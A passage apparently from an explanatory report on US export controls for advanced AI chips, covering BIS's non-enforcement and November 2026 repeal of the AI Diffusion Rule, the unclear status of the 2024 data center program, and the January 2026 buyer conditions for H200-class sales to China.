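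An agency can use a press release to tell officials not to enforce a regulation, but it cannot remove the regulation that way. According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to decide whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. In the meantime, companies had to judge how much risk they were taking.

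The announcement did not suspend the older chip controls. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, reports that BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, for example, to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China.

Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warned its clients not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor". BIS had said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators" of data centers did not have to stop using their chips because of the new guidance, but BIS did not define "bona fide operators". An operator in Riyadh, for example, could not be sure whether BIS considered it bona fide or how long the permission would last.

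BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and said in its notice that it had "never" enforced the rule. The repeal's effect on the October 2024 data center program is less clear. BIS describes the repeal as undoing the changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, which could mean either restoring the program's 2024 text or deleting the program altogether.

Gayed's claim that BIS removed the program is ambiguous because he also says the repeal ended the program's caps, which did not exist until January 2025. Morrison Foerster says BIS removed "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule but kept some parts, including an exception for chip manufacturing. Neither account shows whether a data center can still apply, which depends on the amended wording of section 748.15.

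If the 2024 program survived, it could again be useful to an operator in Saudi Arabia, because the November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for countries on the three lists. A company thinking of applying would still have no example of a successful application.

### Later rules put conditions on buyers

BIS kept using conditions on buyers even as the data center program stalled, and in January 2026 it applied them to sales to China. BIS (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review for applicants that meet certain conditions. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,824) but faster memory.

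Applicants must certify that they meet the conditions and provide supporting data. According to the Federal Register, the conditions include:

- customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access
- a 50% cap on volume, measured against sales of the same product in the United States
- a check on every shipment before export

The customer checks closely resemble what BIS asked of data centers in 2024 and have the same weakness, since they rely on what the buyer knows and chooses to disclose. Verification would probably be harder than in the Gulf. An assurance from the host government would be worth little, because the controls were meant to limit that government's access to advanced computing.

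The shipment check is more reliable, but it can only confirm what is leaving the United States, not where the chips are a year later or how they are being used. The volume cap protects supply for American customers and limits how much computing power China gains, whatever the buyer says about its security.

The rule also produced an odd difference between locations. A Chinese company's application for H200s can be considered case by case if the data center is in Shanghai, but still faces a presumption of denial if it is in Riyadh.

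None of these three conditions requires a new function inside the chip, and BIS had not required one in any other rule by December 2026. Its July rule for the UAE relied on a list of trusted recipients, and the November rule relied on licences and customer checks.

The November rule changed what the US wanted from host governments. In 2024 BIS asked them to promise that the technology would be used safely. Now the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it named import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties. This puts pressure on governments that would never have made such a promise, but US officials still have to discover the evasion before they can punish a government for tolerating it.
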